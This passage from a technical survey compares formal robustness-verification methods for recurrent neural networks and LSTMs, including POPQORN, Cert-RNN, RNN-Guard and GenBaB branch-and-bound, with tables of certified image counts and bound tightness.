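On one vanilla RNN with 32 hidden units, Cert-RNN's radii were on average 1.86 times those of *POPQORN*. Cert-RNN also has formulas for the planes, so it doesn't need an optimisation for every product. *POPQORN* can certify changes to all frames at once, although Du and colleagues state in their slides that it can't. The formulas of Ko and colleagues cover this case, and the radii in the table above are for simultaneous changes to all frames.

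*RNN-Guard* keeps two zonotopes for each set of signals and uses their intersection. Zhang and colleagues tested it on changes to all frames and found that the share of inputs both correctly classified and certified was up to 2.18 times that with one zonotope. They also train networks on the worst loss their enclosure allows, which makes them easier to certify. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use truncated prisms as another way to place planes around LSTM products.

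### Splitting ranges inside an LSTM

When the planes are too loose, a verifier can split the range of one internal signal into two parts. To certify the input, it must certify both parts. In the product example, splitting the cell value's range at 4 reduces the largest gap between the planes from 0.4 to 0.2. This technique, called branch-and-bound, avoids splitting the input coordinates, but $k$ successive splits on every branch still produce $2^k$ cases.

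*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends branch-and-bound to the products in LSTMs. A ReLU is naturally split at zero. For other functions, the paper's method, GenBaB, computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table. Building the table for an LSTM took 761 seconds. GenBaB also accounts for values that feed several operations. For example, the cell state enters both a tanh and the next forget-gate product, so splitting it once tightens the bounds on both.

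GenBaB chooses which signal to split by estimating the improvement in the final margin. It is part of $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, a verifier that also propagates linear bounds and optimises them. The table gives the number of images verified, with all frames allowed to change:

| LSTM | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Prover | $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Not broken by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
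| Digits, 7 frames, 32 units | 0.01 | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 4 frames, 32 units | 1/255 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 4 frames, 64 units | 1/255 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

For the photographs, the experiment excluded images that a basic linear bound could verify or an attack could break. Of the 100 hard cases left, 80 or more remained undecided after up to 300 seconds each. On the digits, better linear bounds verified 19 more images than Prover, and splitting added only 2. At least 84 of the digit images are therefore robust, so much of Prover's drop from 91 percent at 4 frames to 63 percent at 7 comes from loose bounds.

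Lin and Hong (2026) add splitting to *POPQORN*'s bounds. To choose which hidden units to split, they estimate each unit's influence on the predicted class's score and keep the five most influential candidates. They start with the earliest time steps because an early split tightens the bounds at every later step. They split tanh and sigmoid units at the point that leaves the smallest total area between the bounding lines.

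The radius was increased in steps of 0.001 until *POPQORN*'s bounds failed, and splitting was then tried at that radius. On vanilla tanh networks with 64 units, splitting certified 30 of 50 images at 8 time steps, 15 at 12, 11 at 24 and 4 at 32. On LSTMs with 8 units, it certified 38 of the 49 images that had failed at 2 time steps, but 15 of 50 at 7. Each success means that the certified radius grew by at least 0.001, but the counts don't show how much larger the radii became. Error builds up over a longer sequence, so with a fixed number of splits, each split removes a smaller share of it.

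### Gradient bounds and output bounds compared

Both approaches are sound if every range, line and plane is valid, but software errors can still produce false certificates. Shi, Jin and colleagues found a published result in which a verifier reported 96 of 100 images as verified on a feed-forward sigmoid network, although an attack showed that at most 92 could be robust.

An output bound can also certify functions that have no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose the margin is $1 + 5g$, where $g$ is a hard gate that outputs 0 or 1. The margin jumps by 5 at the threshold but never falls below 1, so the decision can't change. A gradient bound can't show this if the gate switches inside the ball.

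Even for smooth functions, a gradient bound certifies too small a radius if the function is steepest on only a small part of the path. For the earlier margin $\tanh(10x) + 0.5$ at $x_0 = 0.5$, the global constant certified a radius of 0.15. The best local constant certifies about 0.39. Evaluating the output range directly certifies almost 0.555, the distance at which the margin reaches zero.

However, a gradient bound can be much better than a crude output bound. The LSTM whose cell state stays at 0.8 gives these limits on how far the cell state could move:

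| Method | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals for the cell state | 0.16 | 0.256 |
| Interval gradient, multiplied by 0.405 | 0.0032 | 0.0214 |
| Parallel lines with shared variables | 0.001 | 0.0016 |
| True change | 0 | 0 |

The gradient bound benefits from the narrow range of sigmoid slopes, and the lines preserve most of the cancellation between the gates. How a method handles shared variables can therefore matter more than whether it encloses gradients or outputs. None of the works above compares the two approaches on the same trained LSTM.

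For a single certificate, an output bound usually takes less computation. Both methods need the ranges of all the pre-activations, but a gradient bound must also enclose the derivatives. The gradient bound gives a constant for each frame, and these constants can certify many noise budgets within the same ball without another run. An output bound has to be recomputed to benefit from a smaller budget, because its lines and planes depend on the size of the ball.

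Longer sequences make both kinds of bound looser. If the enclosure allows each step to multiply a disturbance by anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the combined factor over 50 steps can range from 0.005 to 117. A gradient bound stays useful at every length if the upper limit on the per-step factor is below 1 throughout the ball, as it was for the one-unit tanh network with changes of up to 0.2 per frame.

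An output certificate can hold at every length if each permitted step maps some range of states back into itself and the decision is the same throughout that range. In the one-unit tanh network, the states above 0.6487 met both conditions for changes of up to 0.2. Ryou and colleagues mention earlier work that searches for such ranges automatically, but only in vanilla RNNs. POPQORN, Prover and GenBaB certify one fixed length at a time.
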